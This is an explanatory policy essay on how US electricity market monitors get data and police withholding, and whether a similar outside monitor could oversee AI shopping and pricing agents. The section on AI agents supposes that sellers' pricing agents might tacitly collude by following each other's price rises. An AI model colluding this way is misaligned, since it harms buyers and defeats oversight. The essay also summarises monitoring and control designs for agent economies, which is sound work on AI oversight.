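# Independent market monitors as a model for outside monitoring of AI agents

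## What electricity market monitors are and why they exist

A market monitor is a unit or firm that watches an organized wholesale electricity market, where power plant owners and traders sell electricity to the utilities that supply homes and businesses. It judges whether prices come from real competition, looks for flaws in the market's rules, and tells the regulator when a company seems to have broken them. The United States has seven such markets, each with its own monitor. Six fall under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which requires monitoring and calls each monitor a Market Monitoring Unit in its rules. The seventh covers most of Texas and answers to that state's utility commission.

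### How the market sets its price

A market operator, called either a regional transmission organization (RTO) or an independent system operator (ISO), runs each market and the region's transmission grid. The difference between RTOs and ISOs matters little here. Supply on the grid has to match demand from moment to moment, so the operator brings buyers and sellers together through auctions, one for the following day and others every few minutes during the day.

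In these auctions, plant owners bid by stating how much electricity they would produce and at what price per megawatt-hour (MWh). One MWh is slightly more than an average American home uses in a month. The operator accepts bids starting with the cheapest until it has enough electricity to meet demand. The last accepted bid sets the price that every accepted seller receives, even if the seller bid less.

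Under this pricing rule, a seller too small to move the price gains nothing by bidding above its cost, because a higher bid leaves its payment unchanged and may lose it the sale. If all sellers reason this way, the cheapest set of plants runs. The External Market Monitor for ISO-NE considers this the main benefit of New England's market in its *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026). Real markets are more complicated, because prices differ by location when power lines fill up, and operators also buy backup reserves and, in some regions, capacity, which is a promise to be available in a future period.

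### Why a seller might hold power back

Suppose a region needs 950 megawatts (MW) for one hour and has four plants, each bidding exactly what it costs to run.

| Plant | Owner | Size (MW) | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Eastern | 400 | $10 |
| Coal | Northern | 400 | $20 |
| Gas | Northern | 200 | $30 |
| Oil | Southern | 300 | $80 |

The operator takes all of the nuclear and coal output and 150 MW from the gas plant, whose bid sets the price at $30. Northern makes a profit of $4,000 on its coal plant (400 MW times $10) and nothing on its gas plant.

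Now suppose Northern reports that the gas plant is broken. The operator has to replace its 150 MW with power from the oil plant, which raises the price to $80. Northern's coal plant makes a profit of $24,000, six times as much as before, even though the company sells less electricity. Buyers pay $76,000 for the hour instead of $28,500. Of the extra $47,500, Northern gets $20,000, Eastern gets another $20,000 without having done anything, and the remaining $7,500 covers the added cost of running the oil plant instead of the gas plant.

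Economists call this physical withholding. Northern could raise its profit further, to $30,950, by leaving the gas plant on and bidding it at $79, just below the oil plant's bid. Bidding far above cost like this is called economic withholding. Both kinds of withholding are uses of market power, a seller's ability to profitably raise the price above the competitive level.

Northern's scheme depends on the gap between $30 and $80. If a rival had 150 MW to spare at $31, shutting the gas plant would earn Northern only $400 extra. Withholding is therefore profitable when rivals have little left to offer, typically on very hot or cold days, or in a pocket of the grid that a congested line cuts off from cheaper plants. Buyers do little to cut their use when prices rise, since most households never see the hourly price. *Subpart C—Other Filing Requirements*, in the federal government's online regulations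 (eCFR), caps energy bids at $1,000 per MWh, far above $30, unless a plant's own costs run higher.

This is hard to police because plants do break down and fuel does get more expensive. PJM, which operates the grid and markets in a region stretching from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, saw its average real-time price rise by half in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per MWh, and its total billing reached $80.5 billion. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $9.94 of the $16.99 increase to fuel and related supplies and $1.20 to what it classes as market power. Dividing the increase this way requires the bids and an estimate of each plant's costs, not just the prices.

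Other monitors reached similar conclusions. New England's real-time energy prices rose about 70 percent in 2025 while gas prices rose 105 percent, and the External Market Monitor for ISO-NE found little evidence that suppliers had used market power. Milton (2026), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, reported that prices in the Midwest's market rose 44 percent in the fall of 2025, that gas was also much more expensive, and that behavior was competitive. Outsiders would struggle to check these conclusions because operators publish bids only after a delay and without the bidders' names.

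Sellers may have the opportunity to misbehave even in a year when they behave well. Monitoring Analytics rated the structure of PJM's local energy markets "not competitive" in 2025 but rated participants' behavior competitive. It explains its job by starting from the premise that "competitive outcomes are not automatic", and it says they require effective rules against market power.

### The operator, the monitor and FERC

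Under traditional regulation, officials set a utility's prices based on its costs. In the organized markets, FERC relies on competition to set prices. Federal law still requires FERC to keep wholesale rates just and reasonable, and FERC treats a competitive price as meeting that test. If sellers aren't really competing, the price loses that legal justification, so FERC cares about market power even when no seller has lied to anyone.

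FERC approves the operator's tariff, the rulebook that binds both the operator and the companies that trade. It also investigates and punishes violations. The operator applies the tariff day to day by collecting bids, telling plants when to run and setting prices.

The monitor analyzes the operator's data, publishes reports and passes suspicions to FERC. It cannot fine anyone. Eric Hildebrandt, who heads the monitoring department at California's operator, writes in *ISO Department of Market Monitoring plays an important – and required – role* that the department has no authority to sanction market participants, while FERC can recover profits and add penalties. A monitor also may not administer the tariff, apart from some work on correcting bids.

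Monitors also watch the market operators. Operators choose which plants to run and write the rules they propose to FERC, so their mistakes can cost buyers as much as a seller's manipulation. Potomac Economics, the consulting firm that monitors the Midwest's market, invites complaints about both traders and the operator on its *Midcontinent ISO* page. This puts the firm in an awkward position because the operator pays its fees.

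FERC does some market monitoring itself, but the operator already holds the bids and operating records, which is a reason not to leave all the monitoring to FERC. In *Wholesale Competition in Regions With Organized Electric Markets* (2008), FERC rejected a proposal from Ohio's regulator to put monitors under a joint federal and state board. It saw jurisdictional problems, expected the board to be slow, and doubted that the board could reproduce the close exchange of data between operator and monitor.

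### From Order 2000 to Order 719

Organized electricity markets began to develop in the late 1990s and have been monitored from the start. FERC made monitoring a general requirement in December 1999 with Order 2000, which called on utilities to place their transmission lines under regional operators. FERC (2000) summarized the order the following March and listed market monitoring sixth among an operator's minimum functions.

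Order 2000 met much skepticism. Cinergy, a utility, argued that with efficient transmission the power market should be able to regulate itself, with FERC and the courts as backstops. Another utility, PSE&G, wanted any monitoring requirement to lapse after five years. Several companies called monitoring regulation by the back door, and the Justice Department pointed out that operators had no experience detecting market power. On the other side, a group of Texas cooperatives said that antitrust law and complaints to FERC provided only slow remedies after the damage was done.

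FERC conceded in the order that the concept was "new and not yet well-refined". It asked each operator to design and file a monitoring plan based on data it would collect anyway, and insisted that monitoring would not replace FERC's own authority. It declined to set an end date for the monitoring.

California opened its electricity market in 1998, and a crisis began in the summer of 2000. Wholesale prices rose to many times their earlier level, while a freeze on retail rates kept the largest utilities from passing the cost on. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and rolling blackouts hit the state that year. The causes included drought, short supply and manipulation, meaning deceptive conduct meant to distort prices or payments. Traders at Enron, for example, collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any.

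California's operator already had people watching the market when the crisis began, but detecting problems did little good without a regulator ready to act. FERC did not impose price limits across the whole West until June 2001. Court's *Marketing Monitoring of USA Energy Markets*, a set of FERC slides, says market surveillance became a more important regulatory function after the crisis. FERC set up a new office for market oversight and investigation, and in July 2002 it proposed a common market design. In a 2003 white paper responding to comments on the proposal, FERC presented the design as a cure for the kind of flaws behind the crisis, but it later dropped the plan.

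In May 2005, FERC issued a policy statement that set out the tasks it expected of monitors and a procedure for reporting suspected violations. Complaints in particular regions then led FERC to hold a conference in April 2007, which focused mostly on monitors' independence and who should receive their data and analysis. As a result, FERC issued Order 719 in October 2008, turning policy into binding regulation, now in Title 18 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 35.28(g)(3). The rule gives monitors access to the market operator's data, makes them answer to the operator's board instead of its managers, and defines their core functions.

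### The three core functions

A monitor's first duty is to evaluate the market's existing and proposed rules and recommend changes. FERC described the role as "monitoring, not auditing" and, with thousands of rules to cover, did not expect monitors to review every one systematically. The market operator can ignore a monitor's recommendations. For example, Monitoring Analytics has asked PJM since 2014 to document how it calculates prices in certain cases where customers are paid for cutting their consumption, but PJM has not adopted the recommendation.

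A monitor's advice can also match reforms that market operators seek. The External Market Monitor for ISO-NE recommends that New England stop buying energy efficiency as if it were a power plant and count it as lower demand instead, partly because the monitor found ways to game the current arrangement. The operators of PJM and the Midwest's market have both asked FERC to let them end such purchases.

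The monitor must also report on the market's performance to the operator, FERC, state regulators and market participants at least every quarter, with a longer report once a year. During the drafting of Order 719, a group of utilities wanted monitors to also assess whether the benefits of organized markets reached consumers. FERC refused, saying that monitors are not auditors. A monitor can therefore find a market competitive without assessing whether consumers are better off.

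The monitor's remaining core function is to notify FERC's Office of Enforcement when the behavior of a market participant or the operator may require investigation. It does not have to prove a violation first.

### Internal, external and hybrid monitors

FERC lets each operator choose an internal monitor, an external monitor, or a hybrid of the two. An internal monitor is a department of the operator that reports directly to the board, and an external monitor is an outside firm under contract.

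Western Resource Advocates' *Independent Market Monitoring* (2024) listed each market's monitoring arrangement, and documents from 2025 and 2026 show the same monitors still at work.

| Market operator | Main area | Form | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ISO (CAISO) | Most of California | Internal | Department of Market Monitoring |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | Central plains | Internal | SPP Market Monitoring Unit |
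| ERCOT | Most of Texas | External | Potomac Economics |
| Midcontinent ISO (MISO) | Midwest and part of the South | External | Potomac Economics |
| New York ISO (NYISO) | New York | External | Potomac Economics |
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | External | Monitoring Analytics |
| ISO New England (ISO-NE) | New England | Hybrid | Internal Market Monitor and Potomac Economics |

Potomac Economics holds four of the seven posts, covering the Midwest, New England, Texas (Potomac Economics, *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, 2026) and New York (LeeVanSchaick, *Highlights from the 2025 State of the Market Report*, 2026). Monitoring Analytics, which has existed since August 2008, monitors PJM under a new contract that began in January 2026. PJM (2024) filed that contract with FERC with the monitor's support.

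In New England, the two monitors divide the work. The internal monitor wrote ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026), which describes the year's outcomes. The external monitor, Potomac Economics, compares those outcomes with those in other regions and examines the market's design. California comes close to a hybrid in practice. Its internal department works alongside a committee of at least three outside experts, who may review and comment on the department's analyses, according to the draft chapter *Market Oversight and Data Access*. The draft is part of the planning for a new regional organization in the West. Under it, the department would report to that organization's board as well as California's.

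People have long disagreed about which form works best. In 2008, industrial electricity buyers asked FERC to require hybrids, arguing that an outside monitor is more likely to be independent if the operator is not its main source of income. FERC answered that the operator funds all three forms, and that nobody had shown it a monitor failing because of its form. That answer relies on a lack of complaints, but a monitor too timid to report problems would not generate many. Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, still recommends a hybrid for at least the first three years of any new western market, to get analysis from more than one perspective.

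### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases or price changes, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents that buy, sell, bid and negotiate could do some of what Northern did in the example above, and an observer who saw only the resulting prices would have the same difficulty telling abuse from an honest response to scarcity. Could an outside body, an agent monitor, watch them as a market monitor watches bidders? A market monitor relies on its data, its detection methods, its referrals to an enforcer, its other powers and its independence, and each of these might work unchanged for AI agents, need changing, or fail. Nobody appears to have published a design that adapts the whole institution to AI agents, so the answer has to be inferred from evidence about market monitors and about AI agents.

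## Who would play the market operator's part for AI agents

A shared electricity grid needs a single operator, which receives every bid in the market, and FERC can make monitoring a condition of approving that operator's tariff. AI agents have no comparable need to buy through one company. An agent can buy from any shop that takes a card, and no regulator approves the rules of online commerce as a whole.

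### What agents buy and sell in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Meta were both promoting personal agents that can shop and run errands. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans. On December 2 it opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Meta's agent, Muse, is free. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) noted that both agents can reach a user's email, logins and calendar.

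These agents do more than shop. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot at launch, it turned down a radio invitation for Newton and helped fill in an insurance form. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promoted Muse as a peer to Instagram and WhatsApp and plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta clearly expects it to buy things.

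Industry-wide evidence comes mostly from agents' tools. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Small programs called servers use it to offer agents tools for tasks such as searching a shop or sending money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyze it, grew from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

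Commerce is still a small part of this. Software and IT work made up 90 percent of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together made up about 5 percent. Stein counted downloads but could not see whether agents then used the tools, and the data exclude companies' private tools. The figures are therefore better evidence of trends than of volume.

Companies have moved more cautiously than consumers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, carried out for the Australian government. As of mid-2026, most agents in these businesses either did internal work that staff could check or dealt with customers under strict limits. Firms rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, but consumers' agents had started using companies'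 services as customers.

AI agents that sell goods have a mixed record. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Simpler pricing software, though, has been common among online sellers for years.

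### One purchase seen from four places

Suppose Maya asks her agent to buy a particular coffee grinder for no more than $200. Last week it cost $150 everywhere. Today the agent finds it for $189 and $192 on two shops' own websites, and for $184 from Hilltop, a small company that sells through a large online marketplace. The agent buys from Hilltop with Maya's card. All three sellers let AI agents set their prices.

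The manufacturer may have raised its wholesale price, or the three pricing agents may have settled into following each other's increases. Maya can't tell which, for much the same reason that an outsider couldn't tell Northern's fake outage from a real one.

A monitor could attach itself to the developers of the two agents, to the deployers (Maya and Hilltop), to the marketplace, or to the payment system. In the table, each is assumed to keep full records.

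| Fact | Developer of Maya's agent | Developer of Hilltop's agent | Hilltop | Marketplace | Card network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's $200 limit | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The two offers her agent turned down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hilltop's instructions to its pricing agent | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hilltop's wholesale cost | No | If the agent uses it | Yes | No | No |
| What Hilltop's other customers paid | Only its own users | If the agent uses it | Yes | Yes | Amounts, not items |
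| The other two shops' costs and instructions | No | Only if they use the same developer | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for telling the two explanations apart, and it is nearly empty. An electricity monitor would have every seller's bids, accepted or not, and estimates of every seller's costs.

### The developer

The developer of Maya's agent has the fullest view of her side. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that each Dot gets its own cloud computer and runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, so OpenAI supplies both the model and the computer it shops from. A developer with millions of users could also compare their purchases and notice that the grinder's price rose at three shops in the same week, but it still wouldn't know why. And if Maya ran an open-source agent with a downloaded model on her own computer, the model's developer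 would see nothing.

US law offers little basis for putting a monitor here. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The framework concerns access before release, not conduct in use. It resembles inspecting a power plant before it connects to the grid, which may show what the plant can do but not what its owner will bid on a hot afternoon. California and New York have their own AI safety laws, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these apply only to large developers. Binding monitoring of agents in use would probably need a new statute.

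The EU comes closer, because its AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office authority over developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and it calls for monitoring after release and for independent evaluators. OpenAI signed the code and Meta refused. Every signer with a top-tier model must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people), but none of these covers an overpriced purchase such as a coffee grinder.

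### The deployer

Hilltop knows its own wholesale cost and what it told its pricing agent, so a monitor with access to Hilltop's records could establish whether Hilltop had an honest reason to raise its price. The monitor would need the same access to the other two shops, which may be in different countries, to find out whether the three agents were following each other. Maya is a deployer too, and there are millions of people like her, so nobody is going to put a monitor in each of their homes.

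The AI Act puts duties on deployers, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk, in areas such as education and the administration of justice. Ordinary shopping is not one of these areas. However, under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose agent would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in its terms and instructions, which might unintentionally bring in some shopping agents. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

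The US Federal Trade Commission can require a company to accept an outside assessor, but it usually does so when settling a case against that company, which is too late for routine monitoring. Assigning a monitor to deployers makes more sense where they are few, large and already licensed, as power traders are.

### The marketplace

The marketplace is the closest thing to a market operator in Maya's purchase. It has Hilltop's price history, the prices of every other seller on the site and the record of who bought what. It could spot a group of sellers whose prices rise together. It has no data on the sellers' costs, the instructions to the agents, or the two shops that sell through their own websites.

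A shop may not know which customers are agents, because it can have trouble telling a person from an agent that uses general-purpose tools, such as those that let it operate an ordinary web browser. General-purpose tools made up about half of the downloads that Stein tracked by early 2026. An electricity market operator doesn't have this problem because bidders must register first.

Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. One organization may govern all the agents, several organizations may accept common rules, or there may be no central authority. By this classification, an electricity market and trade inside Hilltop's marketplace both have common rules. But Maya's agent compared offers across the open web, where nobody sets rules for everyone.

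The law also has no equivalent to FERC's approval of tariffs. No US agency approves an online marketplace's rules before it opens, so Congress or a state would have to create that requirement. A marketplace could demand access to sellers' agents in its own contracts, though sellers might then leave for a rival that didn't. In Europe, the Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit, but the auditors check compliance with that law and don't monitor trading.

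### Payments and protocols

A card network's main advantage over a marketplace is that it records the payer, merchant, amount and time for purchases at all three shops. But it generally doesn't record that Maya bought a grinder, and it has no record of the offers her agent turned down, because payment data contains only completed sales. Electricity monitors look for withholding partly in bids that the operator did not accept.

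Financial regulators already supervise banks and payment companies, and Stein's work on payment tools was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities. Payments may therefore be the easiest place to require a monitor by law, though a poor one for judging whether a price was fair. Stein also found a trend toward tools that let agents pay in cryptocurrency, which regulators oversee less and which gives buyers fewer ways to reverse a payment.

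A protocol such as MCP cannot take the payment company's place because it is a published specification that anyone can follow without telling its developers. This is why Stein had to count downloads. The companies that make tools for agents also fall outside the AI Act's main categories, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A protocol could still help by carrying an agent's identity in a standard form, if a law or a payment company required it.

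Some companies will fill more than one of these roles. If Meta takes its cut of Muse's transactions, it will have to record the value of each one, so it will have much of a payment company's information as well as a developer's. It will also earn more when Muse spends more, which is a good reason not to leave the monitoring to Meta.

### Markets built for agents

One could build a market that has an operator instead of searching for an existing one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. Such an economy may be deliberate or may emerge as people adopt agents. It may also be sealed off from the human economy or permeable, so that money and problems can pass between the two. The researchers expect a permeable one to emerge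 by accident unless something changes. In the extreme case, agents just take part in the existing economy, as Maya's did.

They would prefer a deliberately designed market, with auctions to allocate resources and possibly a separate currency for agents. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for different users, and one gives way in return for payment in that currency. A designed market would presumably have an operator, because someone has to collect the bids in an auction. A market that arose by accident would have no operator, and there may be nobody in it who can see the whole system. No single company can decide how permeable the economy is, because that depends on what everyone else does.

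A related proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), is much more specific about what an operator would do. It mainly addresses the possibility that many limited agents, working together, add up to a general intelligence that no developer built or tested. Although this is a different concern from prices, the proposed safeguards look a lot like an electricity market's. A central directory would tie each agent to a verified legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would hold the agent's transactions and decisions. Software would search the trading network for signs of collusion, automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading, and trained human overseers could step in. Agents would post a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an overseer found malice or negligence.

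Whoever ran that directory and log would in effect be a market operator, and a monitor could work from their data much as Monitoring Analytics works from PJM's. Getting anyone to join would be difficult. Hilltop's rivals could keep selling from their own websites, and Maya's agent would go there if the price was better. The researchers warn that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive to run, putting it at a disadvantage against agents without them. They suggest safety certificates that command a higher price, which would work only if buyers valued the certificates.

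The sealed market also involves a tension, because its economic value comes from its effects on the outside world, but every channel to the outside can also let harm out. The proposal has people approve consequential actions at that boundary, but notes that agents might produce too many for people to check. So far both systems are only designs, and neither comes with a regulator like FERC that can require participation.

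### Automated traders in power markets

In electricity markets, monitors already oversee trading by software. *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets* (Kurz and Stricker, 2026) explains that a battery owner makes money by charging when power is cheap or its price is negative and discharging when it is expensive. Prices can change every few minutes, so owners often leave the bidding to software such as Tesla's Autobidder.

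A US monitor's access to bids changes little when software writes them. The software's bid reaches the market operator under the battery owner's name and in the standard format, and the tariff binds the owner whether a person or a program chose the number. FERC's monitoring rule has no separate category for automated bids. Because bids go through the operator, the monitor can examine one without first finding out whether a machine wrote it.

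The EU's regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency (REMIT) now includes rules specifically for algorithmic trading. Since May 2024, a company that trades wholesale energy by algorithm has had to notify its national regulator and the EU's energy agency, ACER. It must also test and monitor its systems, keep orders within set limits and store records for five years. The national regulator can ask the company to describe its trading strategies.

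ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) explains who has to notify. Trading is algorithmic if a program sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. A trading company has to notify even if it bought the program from a vendor, but not if the program only suggests trades and a person then decides. This distinction would transfer well to AI agents, covering an assistant that buys a grinder but not one that only recommends it. The duty would fall on whoever put the agent to work, though, so a law would surely have to exempt consumers like Maya.

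Europe's arrangement is also instructive because it has no single operator. Kurz and Stricker list 17 major short-term electricity exchanges in the EU. The law requires organized marketplaces to give ACER data from their order books, including orders that never led to a trade, and companies must report trades they make elsewhere. Traders must register first, and those from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Exchanges and brokers also watch their own trading, and an ACER release carried by Mondo Visione describes a yearly review of how well prepared they are to detect and report suspicious activity.

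ACER looks for abuse across all this data and passes its suspicions to national regulators for enforcement. According to its *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), it had 453 possible breaches under review at the end of March 2026. Some came from its own surveillance and others from outside reports, and the total is not a count of confirmed breaches.

A law for AI agents could copy this structure by requiring large marketplaces and payment companies to send records of agents' transactions to one monitor, which would have the right to question sellers and developers when something looked wrong. Many companies would then share the reporting duty, in place of a single operator that sees everything. This is an inference from energy trading, where a megawatt-hour in a given place and hour is the same product whoever sells it, so lawmakers could define the market in a few lines. Retail markets are much harder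 to define, so a first attempt would stand a better chance in a trade with fairly standard products and a few dominant platforms, perhaps hotel rooms or event tickets. Even there, the monitor would see only the payment when a hotel sold a room through its own website, and it might not see a cryptocurrency sale at all.

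## How market monitors obtain data

An electricity monitor starts with a market operator that has already collected most of the data, because the operator needs the bids to hold an auction and a record of what each plant produced to pay the winners. Nobody watching Maya's purchase would have an operator like this to get data from.

### The operator's databases

FERC requires each operator to write the monitor's access to data into the operator's tariff. The operator must give the monitor "complete access" to its databases of market information, along with the resources and staff the monitor needs. Anything the monitor creates from the data, even a rearranged copy of the operator's tables, stays under the monitor's exclusive control. Exclusive control matters because the monitor also watches the operator, which would be difficult if the operator's managers could read or edit the monitor's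 working files. FERC adopted these terms in Order 719, seven months after its *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) settled a dispute over PJM's monitor.

Under NYISO's *Data Collection and Disclosure*, part of New York's tariff, the monitor should rely mainly on data the operator gathers in its normal work. The operator can ask companies for the rest. For Northern's gas plant, in the first section's example, the records would divide roughly as follows.

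| Record | Source | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | Northern, in the auction | Whether it asked for $30 or $79 |
| Plant limits, such as start-up time | Northern, with its bid | Whether it made the plant look less flexible than it is |
| Outage report | Northern | That Northern called the plant broken, but not whether it was |
| Dispatch instructions and metered output | Operator | Whether the plant ran as instructed |
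| Prices and payments | Operator | How much more Northern's coal plant earned |
| Fuel and maintenance costs | Northern, on request | Whether the plant really costs $30 to run |
| Operating logs | Northern, on request | Whether the plant was really broken |
| Ownership and bidding contracts | Northern, on request | Whether Northern also controls a rival's plant |

### What only the companies know

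Suppose Northern's plant burns 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each MWh, gas costs $4 per million Btu, and maintenance adds $2 per MWh. The plant then costs $30 per MWh to run. If Northern bids $79, the monitor sees the bid immediately, but whether it is an abuse depends on what Northern paid for gas. If gas costs $11 per million Btu, running the plant costs $79 per MWh, the same as the bid. Gas prices tend to jump on very cold days, when withholding also pays well.

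New York's operator can require companies to disclose their fuel costs, the amount of fuel each plant burns per MWh, and their operating and maintenance expenses. It can ask for contracts or price quotes if a company says that running a plant now would prevent a better sale later. Companies must keep these records, including operating logs, for six years. Cost data also goes into reference levels, which are estimates of what each plant would bid in a competitive market.

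These estimates can go out of date. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* describes a plant that collected more uplift in one month than any other generator. Uplift is a payment that makes up the difference when a plant's market revenue doesn't cover its bid. Part of the plant had been bidding at nearly twice its reference level. FERC's staff phoned the company and concluded that it was bidding close to its real costs but hadn't updated its reference levels. The company then contacted its monitor about updating them, and FERC closed the inquiry. Presumably a plant whose costs have fallen can also bid well above them without attracting attention.

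Monitors also need cost estimates before the auction so they can check bids against them. PJM (2012) asked FERC to approve deadlines for companies to submit bid data and request exceptions, and for PJM and its monitor to reply.

Some useful data lies outside the operator's region. While FERC was drafting Order 719, Pacific Gas and Electric pointed out that California depends heavily on imported power. FERC agreed in the order (Federal Register, 2008) that monitors should seek out data on activity beyond their own region when it would help. New York's tariff allows, but doesn't require, its monitor to share confidential data with a neighboring market's monitor that needs it to investigate market power, manipulation or a design flaw between the two markets.

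### When someone holds data back

A company in New York must promptly provide anything on the tariff's standard list, which covers the costs, logs and contracts described above. It can object only by arguing in good faith that the item isn't on the list. If NYISO asks for something else, the company can object that the request is irrelevant, too burdensome or extraordinarily sensitive, and NYISO then considers narrowing it. If the company still doesn't provide the data, NYISO can start a formal dispute, agree to binding arbitration, or go to a court or regulator.

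The monitor relies on the operator to take all of these steps against one of the operator's own customers, which is odd because the monitor is supposed to be independent of both.

Lying to a monitor is riskier for a company than refusing to give it data, because FERC has a duty of candor rule against false or misleading statements. Six of the 24 investigations that FERC staff opened in fiscal year 2025 involved possible violations of that rule. In one case that FERC closed that year, staff looked into whether a company had lied to its monitor about why it ran a plant uneconomically, but the evidence didn't support a violation.

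The power company Terra-Gen paid a $4.95 million penalty in a 2026 settlement that covered several violations. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that Terra-Gen told FERC's staff it had learned of the monitor's inquiry only after filing an earlier report, and that the staff found this statement misleading. Terra-Gen admitted violating the duty of candor.

Operators also sometimes fail to hand over data. In a case that FERC summarized in 2025 without naming the operator, a monitor requested data and the operator initially didn't produce certain documents. The monitor referred the matter to FERC, whose staff investigated whether the operator had violated its tariff and bylaws. They studied documents from both sides and interviewed the operator's employees, but found no evidence that it had knowingly or deliberately failed to comply. The operator had produced the missing documents after meeting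 with the monitor, and told FERC that it planned to improve how it dealt with the monitor. FERC closed the case without a penalty.

Most importantly, the monitor got its documents. But the case suggests a limit to "complete access". A monitor can search a database by itself but has to ask for internal documents, and it may not know which ones exist. An operator that is merely careless seems to have little to fear from FERC if it eventually cooperates.

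### FERC's own copy

FERC used to request data from operators case by case. Its *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012), better known as Order 760, made the six operators FERC regulates send data continuously. The data must include bids, the amounts and prices the operators accepted, each plant's output, estimates of plants' costs, and uplift payments. FERC now receives an average of about 39 gigabytes a day.

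Trade groups for utilities and power producers asked whether this would duplicate the monitors' work. FERC replied that it alone could look across all the markets. A company might, for example, lose money on trades in one region to move a price it profits from in another, and each region's monitor would see only half of the scheme. FERC also gets data from a major energy exchange and from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. These data can show whether a company that sells power at a loss has a larger bet on the price falling.

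A second copy also lets FERC catch things that a monitor misses or would prefer not to raise. In fiscal year 2025, its staff carried out 1,920 reviews of electricity trading, some after talking to monitors. They opened 36 inquiries as a result and sent ten cases to FERC's investigators.

But FERC's copy isn't entirely independent of the monitors. In the Midwest, the monitor calculated some of the data used to correct bids and didn't pass it on to the operator. FERC told the operator to get this data from the monitor or have the monitor send it directly to FERC. An error in the monitor's calculations could therefore end up in FERC's data.

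The copy is also incomplete. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, wanted FERC to collect each generator's actual costs, revenues and profits. It argued that FERC couldn't otherwise tell whether prices matched those of a competitive market. FERC declined because operators didn't have this information and FERC would have had to collect it from the companies. FERC therefore receives the cost estimates but not the figures behind them. A monitor that has examined Northern's gas bills can have information that FERC would need to request.

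### Who else can see the data

Northern's rivals would want to see its bids and fuel contracts. PJM's *OATT Attachment M* (2022) allows the monitor to collect and use confidential information only for its official duties. But a later markup of the same rules by PJM (2022) requires the monitor to give FERC or the CFTC any information they request, even if it is otherwise confidential.

The trade groups worried that outsiders could then get the data from FERC under the Freedom of Information Act. FERC said it expected the act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information to protect most of the data, but it couldn't rule out requests.

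State regulators get much less information from monitors than FERC does. They may ask a monitor for tailored information about general market trends, as long as the work doesn't interfere with the monitor's main duties and isn't meant to help a state enforcement case. Illinois's regulator objected to these limits and said states had a good record of protecting confidential information. FERC rejected the objection in 2009. It didn't want monitors to have to research each state's disclosure laws, and it thought requests for enforcement purposes would inevitably expose individual companies.

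New York's tariff allows the monitor to give a state regulator confidential data if the company agrees, or if the regulator's chief lawyer certifies in writing that the law protects the data and that the state won't use it for enforcement. The company first gets a chance to object. A state can also ask FERC to order the release of data that the monitor withholds. So a state regulator that suspects Northern of raising bills for the state's residents can learn a good deal about the market from the monitor, but it will have to find evidence against Northern elsewhere.

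FERC requires market operators to publish bids, without the bidders' names, within three months unless it approves a different period. Most markets previously waited six months. An operator can propose a shorter delay, or a four-month delay if it shows a danger of collusion. It can also propose a date for revealing the names.

Public utilities wanted much more openness. Two of their associations asked for immediate release with names attached, and another group pointed out that Australia, England and Wales published bids almost in real time. They argued that letting more people examine the data would help expose manipulation. The risk is that sellers could also use the data to collude. If Northern and Eastern had an understanding to bid high, recent bids with names attached would let each check that the other was keeping to it. FERC also considered bidding strategies valuable trade secrets,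 and left each operator and its members to decide whether to go further.

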